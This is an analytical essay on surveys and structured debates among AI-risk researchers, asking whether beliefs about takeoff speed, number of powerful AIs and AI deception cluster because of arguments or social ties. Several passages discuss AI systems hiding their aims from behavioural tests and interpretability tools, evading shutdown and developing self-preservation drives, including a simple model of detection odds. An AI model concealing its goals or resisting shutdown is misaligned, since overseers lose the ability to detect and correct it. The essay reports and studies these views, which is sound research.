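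The mix of employers can affect a survey's overall results. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and the average estimate of existential risk from AI was 23%. The average answer to question 2 here was 40%, even though Clarke's question also counted misuse, which should have made the estimates in that survey higher.

MIRI respondents probably account for part of the difference, since leaving them out lowers the average among people who named an employer from 37% to 28%. The answer format may explain some of the rest. Clarke and colleagues offered a list with 14 probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%, while Bensinger asked for a number.

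The survey also shows that insiders find it hard to judge what their own field thinks. In 2017 Bensinger and a researcher from outside MIRI estimated that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did so. Opinion may have shifted, but Bensinger thought the result also cast some doubt on the estimate. The published maps of camps come from insiders too, and nobody has checked most of them against a survey.

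### Eight colleagues at DeepMind

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports how eight members of the team in 2022 rated 43 arguments that Yudkowsky had made for expecting AI to destroy humanity. The ratings ranged from "agree" to "disagree", and some members added anonymous comments. Several of the arguments touch on takeoff, polarity or deception.

| Belief | Yudkowsky's argument | The team's response |
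|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Fast gains in ability are likely, and may break many of the conditions that alignment relies on at once | Among the most divisive |
| Polarity | Someone must carry out a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI | Among the most rejected |
| Polarity | Several sufficiently intelligent AIs can probably act as one | Among the most divisive |
| Deception | Watching an AI's behaviour can't reveal facts that it might want to hide | Three of the four people who commented agreed |

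People who worked on the same team and discussed the arguments together still disagreed about takeoff. One thought that once AI reached roughly human level, both AI development and the wider world would probably "get very crazy very fast". Another doubted that fast gains were likely, but agreed that they would break the conditions alignment relies on if they happened. A third mostly agreed, but pointed out that fast progress needn't be discontinuous.

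They agreed much more about pivotal acts. Most thought somebody had to end the period of acute danger, but not through one sudden move by a small group. Several preferred cooperation between companies, better regulation, or people working with the help of limited AI systems. This is mainly a view about what people should do and is only loosely related to polarity. Someone could oppose a pivotal act because they think it would work and leave one project with too much power.

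Agreement with the argument about hidden deception is also a poor measure of whether someone expects AIs to be deceptive. You can agree that a deceptive AI would pass behavioural tests and still think that AIs probably won't be deceptive. One person made a similar point about the related argument that training an AI to look harmless to the tools that read its thoughts teaches it to evade those tools. This person wrote that it was unclear whether such training would produce a deceptive model or an aligned one.

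Readers can't tell from the published ratings whether the three beliefs went together in the same people. The team sorted each row from "agree" to "disagree", so the first column might show one person's answer on takeoff and another's on pivotal acts.

Suppose four of the eight agreed with one argument and four with another. If *a* people agreed with both, the correlation between the two is

$$r=\frac{a-2}{2}$$

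The correlation could be −1 (nobody agreed with both), 0 (two people did) or 1 (all four did), and the sorted rows would look the same in each case. The blank template that the organiser later shared had a column for each person, so answers were linked to people before the sorting. But even with the unsorted answers, eight people are too few to estimate the correlation well. If the true correlation were zero, the observed one could easily be anywhere between −0.7 and 0.7.

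In the comments, some people did connect their beliefs through argument. For example, one person agreed that limited AI systems wouldn't be enough to make the world safe, but only if countries and companies can't cooperate to avoid building AGI. Someone accepted that a pivotal act would require an AI capable of killing everyone, but only if limited systems weren't enough. For a person who reasons this way, several answers depend on a single crux, whether cooperation is possible.

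The team also found that ratings could hide disagreement, because people often accepted an argument as stated but thought it mattered much less than Yudkowsky did. In hindsight, the organiser would have preferred separate ratings for whether a statement was true and how much it added to the risk. The organiser had hoped other groups would repeat the exercise, which would have allowed a comparison between workplaces, but it seems none did.

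### Safety researchers and other AI experts

Field's survey of AI experts compares professions instead of employers. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, academics 66.3% and people in industry 16.3%. These percentages fit a total of 86 people, not the full 111, so the safety group probably had eight members. The group's average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven members rated the statements.

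Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
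| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers were much less likely than the others to think that people overstate the risks or that we can always switch a system off. Academics and people in industry answered most statements similarly.

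The statement about self-preservation and control comes closest to being about deception, because an AI with such drives might have a reason to hide them. Safety researchers rated it only about a third of a point higher than everyone else did, a gap that could easily be due to chance with seven people. So profession predicted how worried people were much better than it predicted this belief about how AI systems would behave.

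It's also hard to separate profession from social ties here. Most of the people Field invited had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship through which Field ran the survey. The safety researchers' answers might therefore reflect their profession, what the fellowship taught, or how it chose its fellows.

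### Two clusters of statements or two camps of people

The "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" clusters are groups of statements, not groups of experts. Field drew a line between two statements if people's ratings of them had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. The diagram included only the statements with the strongest correlations, so the pattern looks tidier than it would with the full set of answers.

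A correlation of 0.25 is weak, since one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25²). With 111 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.42, so some of the lines might represent correlations close to zero.

A single scale of worry could also produce this diagram. Suppose experts differ only in how worried they are, and each statement has a correlation of 0.6 with worry, positive for the alarming statements and negative for the reassuring ones. Two statements of the same kind then have a correlation of 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), which is enough for a line between them. An alarming and a reassuring statement have a correlation of −0.36, and the rule as Field states it leaves out negative correlations, so the diagram would show two separate clusters.

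If there were two camps, answers should bunch around two points. The published averages and standard deviations (a measure of spread) aren't enough to check this. The standard deviations are between 1.03 and 1.32. An equal split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would give 2, so the sample isn't split evenly between two extreme camps. But an equal split between "agree" and "disagree" would give 1, so two moderate camps remain possible.

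Such camps couldn't simply correspond to professions. About half of the sample agreed that AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, but less than a tenth of the sample were safety researchers. Most people who held this "agent" belief must therefore have worked in universities or industry.

People's answers on strategy predicted their beliefs about as well as their jobs did. Those who wanted to build AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted to build it rated it 1.8. This gap is almost the same size as the one between academics and safety researchers. It fits the idea that people's beliefs lie on a scale of worry, since someone who thinks an off switch will always work has less reason to wait.

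The statement that AIs may deserve moral concern doesn't fit so well. It had little correlation with the other beliefs across the sample. Field describes support for it as similar across professions, but safety researchers rated it a point higher than academics did. If that gap is real, safety researchers share a belief that doesn't simply follow from being worried, as one would expect of a camp. But with only seven people, the gap may just be a feature of that group of fellows.

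### University, sector and field

Interviews with a broader group of AI researchers also found little difference between academia and industry. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, analysed 97 conversations of 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates explained two arguments to each researcher and recorded whether they considered each one valid: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

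Academics and industry researchers were about equally likely to accept both arguments, and age made little difference. AI subfields differed more. For example, researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, seemed more sympathetic to the arguments than those in computer vision. But Gates called the subfield data chaotic and didn't trust most of it.

University rank was a better predictor. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments. Among 67 researchers, the rank correlation, which compares the order of people's answers instead of their exact values, had a magnitude of 0.37. Researchers who rejected the arguments also tended to have a lower h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written.

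The university result has a p-value of about 0.002, so chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about twice in a thousand tries. But Gates looked through dozens of graphs and correlations and didn't correct for how many there were. Under the simplest correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, the result would remain significant with up to 27 tests. The correlation could well be real, but another study would need to confirm it.

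People's beliefs about AGI mattered more to their concern about AI risk than where they worked. Thinking that AGI would happen at all was almost a prerequisite for concern, and people who expected it sooner were more interested in alignment research. This connects two beliefs, but neither is about takeoff, polarity or deception. An AI with an incentive to avoid being shut off might deceive people, but it might also resist openly.

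Only three of the 97 researchers already worked on alignment. All three were academics, accepted both arguments and expected AGI within 50 years. People who reject those arguments have little reason to work on alignment, so we'd expect to see this apparent cluster of beliefs even if the three had no contact with one another.

### Attempts to change experts' minds

People who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more likely to accept the arguments when Gates presented them. Field found a similar pattern among experts. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23).

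Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they don't know the research. That may be right, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. People who work in AI safety need to know its vocabulary, whatever convinced them to join.

An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field ran a small one. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three of the texts were warnings:

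- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about alignment;
- an essay by Bill Joy, mostly about the dangers of other technologies;
- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner.

The fourth text, used for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Average worry seemed to rise slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Participants liked Russell's excerpt best.

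Field took this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect from a few minutes of reading, since only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each text. Reading a single excerpt is also very different from spending years among colleagues who keep returning to the same ideas.

Conversations may have more influence on beliefs. Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Those who had said during the interview that they'd changed their mind were more likely to report a lasting effect (rank correlation 0.49).

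The two results aren't directly comparable. Field measured changes in specific ratings, while Gates asked whether there had been any lasting effect, without measuring its direction or size. Some people might have said yes to be polite to an interviewer they had met. There was also no comparison group of people who had talked to Gates about something else.

### AGI dates and worry among safety leaders

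In the February 2026 survey from the Summit on Existential Security, the 59 respondents' median estimate of the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing was 2033. Their median estimate of the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to think the risk was higher, but the correlation was only −0.25. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, so it just includes zero.

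Most of the disagreement about risk was unrelated to when respondents expected AGI. The middle half of respondents put AGI between 2031 and 2036. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, someone who said 2031 would on average have given a risk about 8 percentage points higher than someone who said 2036. The middle half of risk estimates covered a much larger range, from 14% to 50%.

The 2100 deadline can't explain much of the link either. Someone who expects AGI in 2031 is allowing 69 years for things to go wrong, compared with 64 for someone who expects it in 2036.

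The correlation might be stronger in a more varied group, since all of the leaders' dates were between 2027 and 2045. If a wider group followed the same trend with the same scatter around it, but its dates were *k* times as spread out, the correlation would be

$$r_{\text{wider}}=\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

If the dates were twice as spread out, the correlation of −0.25 would become −0.46. AI researchers in general do give a much wider range of dates, but the same trend may not hold among them.

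Respondents also interpreted the question about risk differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. So two people could have imagined the same future and given very different risk estimates, which would weaken any correlation with other beliefs.

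Their views on funding differed more. Respondents rated whether people working on existential risk should spend more or less on each problem, from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards spending less.

This is not necessarily a division into two camps, because the question was about changes to current spending. Someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think the problem already gets enough money. The question also combined every kind of takeover by misaligned AI, so a person who feared sudden deception by one system and a person who feared a slow loss of control to many systems would both have answered "more".

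The leaders agreed more about takeovers by people. Forty-three of the 59 wanted to spend more on preventing a person or group from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent dictatorship, and the average answer was 0.78. Their answers relate to polarity because such a takeover would concentrate power. But they are weak evidence of whether the leaders expected one AI to gain power for itself, and someone might support more spending just because few people had worked on the problem.

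The published results don't break answers down by employer, so they can't show whether, for example, people from Constellation answered differently from people at AI companies. Commenters who discussed the camps had to rely on their own knowledge of who attended.

### The community polls of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) ran two sets of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum that included statements about polarity and deception. CaML is an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings.

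Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, asked whether multipolar worlds would "compete away" more than 90% of the value that people would otherwise have preserved. The question concerns the consequences of a multipolar outcome, so a person could agree while thinking such an outcome very unlikely. Some commenters revealed more. Dawn Drescher, for example, thought that we were heading towards a multipolar world and that this made futures with vast amounts of suffering much more likely.

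The following month, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked whether respondents agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model. The statement assumes that deceptive AIs will exist, so agreeing with it doesn't mean expecting them. Another statement in the same set, that most current evidence of misalignment is really models playing a role, was a better measure of scepticism.

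According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84% of forum respondents agreed that deceptive AIs could evade the tools. A panel of 14 researchers was much more divided, averaging 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought reasonable precautions would usually prevent the problem, while another expected an arms race between the AIs and the tools.

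That difference may not mean that specialists and the wider community think differently about deception, because the panel wasn't typical of alignment researchers. A reader counted about five of its 14 members who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, plus two others who focused on suffering. CaML accepted that the panel leaned this way. Anyone on the forum could vote, so the larger group probably included many people who don't do alignment research.

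The wording of the questions was also a problem. One reader told Brazilek and colleagues that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on how they defined the terms. Others changed their votes after learning what a question meant.

CaML published the average and spread for each statement, but no correlations between statements. Correlating views on polarity and deception would require matching each person's votes across polls that ran six weeks apart. The 14 panellists rated only the second set of statements, which included none about multipolar worlds. Even if they had rated both sets, a sample of 14 could easily show a correlation anywhere between −0.53 and 0.53 when there is no true correlation.

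## The case that arguments explain why the beliefs go together

The simplest explanation for clustering is that the three beliefs support one another. A researcher who expects a fast takeoff has a reason to expect a single winner as well, and doesn't need a mentor to point it out. Set out in full, the case has four steps:

- A fast takeoff makes a unipolar outcome more likely.
- A misaligned AI can hide its aims more easily if takeoff is short and there are few other AIs like it.
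- A person's view of how AI advances, by sudden insight or by steady scaling (more computing power and data), affects all three beliefs.
- People who reason well from the same starting point will therefore hold the same package.

### Speed and the number of winners

The link between takeoff and polarity is the strongest of these. Hanson explained that it depends on whether takeoff is shorter than the top project's lead over the next one.

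As a rough model, let the lead vary at random around an average of *L*, following an exponential distribution (short leads are common and long ones rare). The chance that the lead outlasts a takeoff of length *T* is then

$$P(\text{lead} > T) = e^{-T/L}$$

| Length of takeoff | Average lead of six months | Average lead of two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 96% | 61% |
| 1 month | 85% | 14% |
| 6 months | 37% | about 0% |
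| 2 years | 2% | about 0% |

If the leader is six months ahead, a two-year takeoff almost certainly produces several powerful AI projects, while a one-month takeoff probably produces only one. If the leader is two weeks ahead, even a one-month takeoff usually produces more than one. So two people can agree about takeoff and accept the argument but still disagree about polarity, because one of them expects rivals to shorten the lead by stealing or copying the leader's methods.

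The model also leaves out what happens once there is a leader. The leader might not use its advantage, or might not be able to turn better software into control of factories and armies. A single winner could also emerge from a slow takeoff if each success makes the next one easier, as Hanson and Yudkowsky both recognised in 2008.

### Speed and hiding

A short takeoff gives people less time to catch an AI that is hiding its aims. If they have a 5% chance of catching it each month, the chance that it stays hidden is 90% over two months, 29% over two years and 5% over five years.

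The number of AIs also affects whether deception is likely to succeed. If ten deceptive AIs each had an independent 5% risk of being caught each month, there would be only a 36% chance that all of them would go undetected for two months, and catching one would probably lead people to inspect the others. Someone who expects a single AI therefore has another reason to expect successful deception.

But this argument is about whether deception works, and an AI might try it and fail. The constant 5% is also doubtful, because if people remove the clumsy deceivers first, the ones left are better at hiding. This was part of Christiano's argument in 2019 for expecting deception in a slow takeoff. I therefore expect a much weaker correlation between takeoff and deception than between takeoff and polarity, even among people who reason perfectly.

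### Sudden insight or steady scaling

One view about how AI progresses seems to produce each familiar set of beliefs about takeoff, polarity and deception. If AI advances mainly through sudden insights, a laboratory with the right idea could leap ahead within weeks and keep its method secret. Its AI might deceive too well to be caught before anyone had practised on a weaker version. If AI advances mainly through scaling, ability rises roughly in line with spending, rivals can buy chips too, and testers see many clumsy attempts at deception before they see a skilled one.

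The inference about polarity could easily be reversed, though. An insight may fit on a few pages, so one departing employee can take it to a rival. An enormous data centre is much harder to copy, so steady scaling might leave only two or three projects competing. Scaling doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff either, since AIs that arrived gradually could still take over AI research and speed it up.

People also draw different conclusions from the same view of progress. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, records a long debate between people worried about AI and sceptics. The sceptics argued that AI capable of causing extinction would need fundamental breakthroughs, while the worried side thought that combining or extending existing methods might be enough. The sceptics expected a long wait because new insights were needed, whereas people who hold the familiar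 package of beliefs expect a sudden leap for the same reason.

### What the case predicts

If arguments explain the clustering, researchers should be able to say how their beliefs are connected. When they change one belief, they should also revise the beliefs connected to it. Researchers who disagree should move closer to each other's views when they exchange reasons.

How much they should revise depends on the strength of the link. Let *p* be the probability someone gives to a fast takeoff, *a* the chance of a unipolar outcome if takeoff is fast, and *b* the chance if it is slow. Then

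$$P(\text{unipolar}) = ap + b(1-p), \qquad \text{change in } P(\text{unipolar}) = (a-b) \times \text{change in } p$$

Suppose someone gives a unipolar outcome an 80% chance if takeoff is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If they raise their probability of fast takeoff from 30% to 70%, their overall probability of a unipolar outcome should rise by 24 percentage points. For someone whose two estimates are 55% and 45%, the same change should raise it by only 4 points. Both people think speed favours a single winner, but an observer would hardly notice the second person's revision.

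The claim that good reasoners from the same starting point hold the same package of beliefs is therefore too strong. They would also need the same estimates of *a* and *b*, which depend on security, the economics of AI and much else. Careful people whose estimates differ can end up with mixed packages.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most thorough test of whether exchanging reasons brings people's views on AI risk closer together. The test followed a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events in general, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, and critics suggested that the two groups hadn't engaged with each other enough.

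In April and May 2023 the institute therefore brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and given good explanations. Nine were superforecasters and two domain experts. The organisers expected the 11 concerned participants to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

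The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and related material. Participants could argue on a private forum, and each had a call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
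| Concerned: median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned: mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned: range | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics: median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics: mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics: range | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptical group's, down from 250 times.

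The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had become much more active since the release of GPT-4 that March. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting a corrected typing error.

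The participant who moved probability to takeover shows a limitation of the headline question. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that left the world economy or population tiny for a million years. Someone who expected many AIs to remove people from power permanently but leave them alive could therefore have given a low number.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

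Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the two sides disagreed.

| Explanation | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too little engagement, poor participants or misunderstanding | Evidence against, called "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion | Long hours; each side could summarise the other's arguments |
| Different expectations for the years to 2030 | Explains little | Any single question about these years accounted for roughly 5–10% of the disagreement |
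| Different expectations for the longer term | Substantial support | The two sides were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years |
| Deeper differences in worldview | Seems to matter | Different views about which kinds of evidence to trust |

The first verdict counts most against the idea that people disagree only because they haven't heard the arguments. In the final survey, each side listed the other's best points in much the same terms as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people can summarise an argument without feeling its force, but it's hard to see what another few hours of explanation would have added. Field's experiment, where a short reading barely changed experts' ratings, could have failed for lack of time, but participants in this study had plenty.

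The finding about the longer term bears most directly on takeoff. Both sides thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 (the median probability was 88% among concerned participants and 90% among sceptics). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and businesses and governments to adopt AI slowly or decide not to use it.

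That looks like a disagreement about takeoff, with the sceptics expecting a very slow one. But the dates measure it only imperfectly, because "displaced" is ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the word would cover people who willingly defer to trustworthy AI advisers, or who gradually turn themselves into artificial minds.

Concerned participants also thought an advanced AI would very probably develop goals that put people in danger. Sceptics agreed that it could, but saw no compelling reason to think such goals were much more likely than others. So the people who expected AI to pull away quickly also tended to expect it to be dangerous.

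This is weaker evidence of clustering than it seems, because the organisers chose people from the two ends of a scale of risk. Choosing people this way makes beliefs look more strongly correlated than they are, as it does with the guests in public debates.

### Could participants state the links?

Some participants connected their beliefs by argument. When asked for the sceptics' best points, a concerned participant with the alias Stella wrote that if progress is continuous, many AIs will be nearly as capable as the best one, and they may have reasons to stop it from hacking into military computers. Most stories of AI killing everyone assume that one AI is much smarter than every other agent, not just people. This argument links a slow takeoff to a multipolar outcome, and both to a lower risk.

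A sceptic called Dean linked takeoff to deception. He argued that AIs below superintelligence would be bad at deceiving people and would get caught. He also thought that deception uses up resources, so a deceptive system would probably perform worse than an honest one. The first argument relies on a period in which AIs are still weak, so it is much weaker if that period lasts only a week. The second holds at any takeoff speed.

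The forecasts are less tidy. The concerned side gave a median 15% chance that the computing power needed to match the best performance in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month, while the sceptics gave 2%. The concerned side also gave a higher chance that a large model would demonstrate sustained deception of human experts by 2030 (15% against 5%). But only the sceptics would have become more worried after such a demonstration. The concerned side's median estimate of catastrophe was 18% if it happened and 21% if it didn't. Perhaps they expected capable AIs to deceive people anyway, and would have been relieved that someone had caught one. Several gave a similar reason when they considered a related question about AIs evading shutdown.

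The concerned participants otherwise agreed, but they were split on whether rapid economic growth would make catastrophe more or less likely. They had broadly similar expectations about growth, and all gave at least a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. They also reasoned carefully about those expectations. Six thought that such growth would make catastrophe less likely, because it would show that people could control very powerful AI. The other five thought it would make catastrophe more likely.

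Some links also changed with more thought. One question asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if, by 2030, there had been two separate events in which AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Their answers on the second occasion ranged from 6% to 90%.

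People weren't good at predicting their own changes of mind either. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered those estimates during the project because governments had started paying attention. Rosenberg and colleagues thought these answers seemed inconsistent. A researcher may sincerely describe how her beliefs are linked and still be wrong about what would happen if one of them changed.

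None of this directly measures the link between takeoff, polarity and deception. Participants estimated the chance of catastrophe given each event, but not, for example, the chance of deception given a fast takeoff. Rosenberg and colleagues leave the correlations between their questions to future work. Their published data would allow a rough check of whether the two forecasts about sudden efficiency gains and deception are correlated, but with 22 people, a true correlation of zero could easily show up as anything between −0.42 and 0.42. Within one side, the choice of participants would distort the result less, but the range would widen to between −0.60 and 0.60.

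### The best crux

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes and forecast the most promising. The crux that most reduced the two sides' disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

In one typical pair, Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.20%, and Yael, who was concerned, started at 22.9%.

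| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two probabilities of the finding by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. They concluded that the expected gap would fall from 22.7 to 21.5 points, or about 5%. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7 points, a fall of 4.5%. The results probably differ because Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

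The gap between Yael and Blake would widen if METR found the abilities. It shrinks on average only because both think METR probably won't find them, which would make Yael a little less worried. Blake's estimate would barely change in either case. The median sceptic would respond more strongly to the finding, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance.

A small effect was almost inevitable. If a single event before 2030 were likely and decisive, the two sides would already have taken it into account and would disagree less. Anyone who puts the probability at 0.1% must think they are very unlikely to raise it to 10% soon, or their estimate today would be higher. The 5% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much arguments matter, though it does suggest that the disagreement isn't about one missing fact that everyone will know by 2030.

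### Waiting for peers to change their minds

Among the questions with an answer by 2030, the most informative one for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

For the concerned side, the question was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah) would say that their estimated probability of existential catastrophe had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For the sceptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

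These effects are large if the events happen, but participants thought they probably wouldn't. Weighted by its probability, the question about alignment researchers gave the median concerned participant 2.4% of the information they would get from knowing whether AI causes a catastrophe. The figure for sceptics and superforecasters was 1.2%.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests two explanations. People may want to agree with their peers, or they may assume that peers whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only after seeing strong new evidence. It considers the second more likely. If so, the finding is compatible with the view that arguments and evidence drive belief, because people would be treating a peer's change of mind as a sign that such evidence exists.

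But each side mostly listened to warnings from its own group. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they would completely ignore a change of mind among those researchers. One of the sceptics, Gus, said that alignment researchers thought very differently from him and that his response would depend on why they had changed their minds. That is reasonable, but it means that a good argument might have more effect when it comes from people who think like the listener.

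### Different starting points

Failure to converge would count against the participants' reasoning only if they had started from the same assumptions. They hadn't, and two people who handle evidence perfectly can stay far apart for a long time. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if catastrophe is coming}}{\text{chance of the evidence if it isn't}}$$

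Suppose both sides agree that some new evidence is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A sceptic who started at 0.1% would move to 1%, and someone who started at 25% would move to 77%. The gap between them would grow from 25 points to 76, even though they made the same update. To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence more than 300 times as likely if catastrophe is coming, and eight weeks of discussion between people who already know the main arguments is unlikely to supply it.

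The two sides' starting points differed in ways that go well beyond AI. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, had often led to the extinction of others. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of all the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of all the things that would have to go right for it to survive. With six independent steps at 70% each, the first method gives a 12% chance of extinction and the second an 88% chance.

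Caution can also lead people to opposite views. Some people treat "AI will probably change things modestly" as the cautious view because it is the less dramatic forecast, while others think caution means preparing for the most powerful AI that might plausibly arrive. A town might sensibly do both with its river, budgeting for an ordinary water level next year but building its flood wall for the worst flood in a century. Some researchers also doubt that we can learn anything from long theoretical arguments until there is direct evidence. They may give a probability in a survey without having a settled one in mind.

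In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) also thinks informed people disagree mainly because they sincerely hold different assumptions. He finds self-interest too glib an explanation, because many people who worry about AI have given up fortunes they could have made by building it, and sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone. He thinks people differ in how much evidence they need and how comfortable they are with simple models.

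Nielsen compares this with climate science early in the twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström disagreed about whether people could warm the planet because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus came decades later. Better models and observations settled the question, which suggests it is unremarkable that eight weeks of debate did not produce agreement. Nielsen adds that AI may be harder to settle, because nobody can model in detail what something much cleverer than people would do.

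Nielsen also reached a mixed set of beliefs by argument. He thinks the main danger is that superintelligence would help people discover cheap ways to cause mass death, whether or not any AI escapes control. He allows for sudden jumps in ability and expects several parties to build superintelligence unless one achieves total dominance. His argument doesn't require any AI to deceive anyone. He also complains that people who find rogue AI implausible often dismiss the whole risk, when they could doubt rogue AI and still accept the other dangers.

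The appeal to starting points defends the participants as good reasoners, but it moves much of the explanation from their arguments to their assumptions. If people at one organisation share a package of beliefs because they share assumptions, we still need to explain why they share those assumptions. The causes can be social even when the assumptions are sincere. Nielsen himself says that people tend to side with a tribe that looks successful, and that anyone who works on safety at a leading AI company has probably been selected for beliefs that suit the market.

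### Who has been right so far

One way to choose between starting points is to see which side makes better predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on these questions overall.

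On AI, though, the experts did better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
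| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

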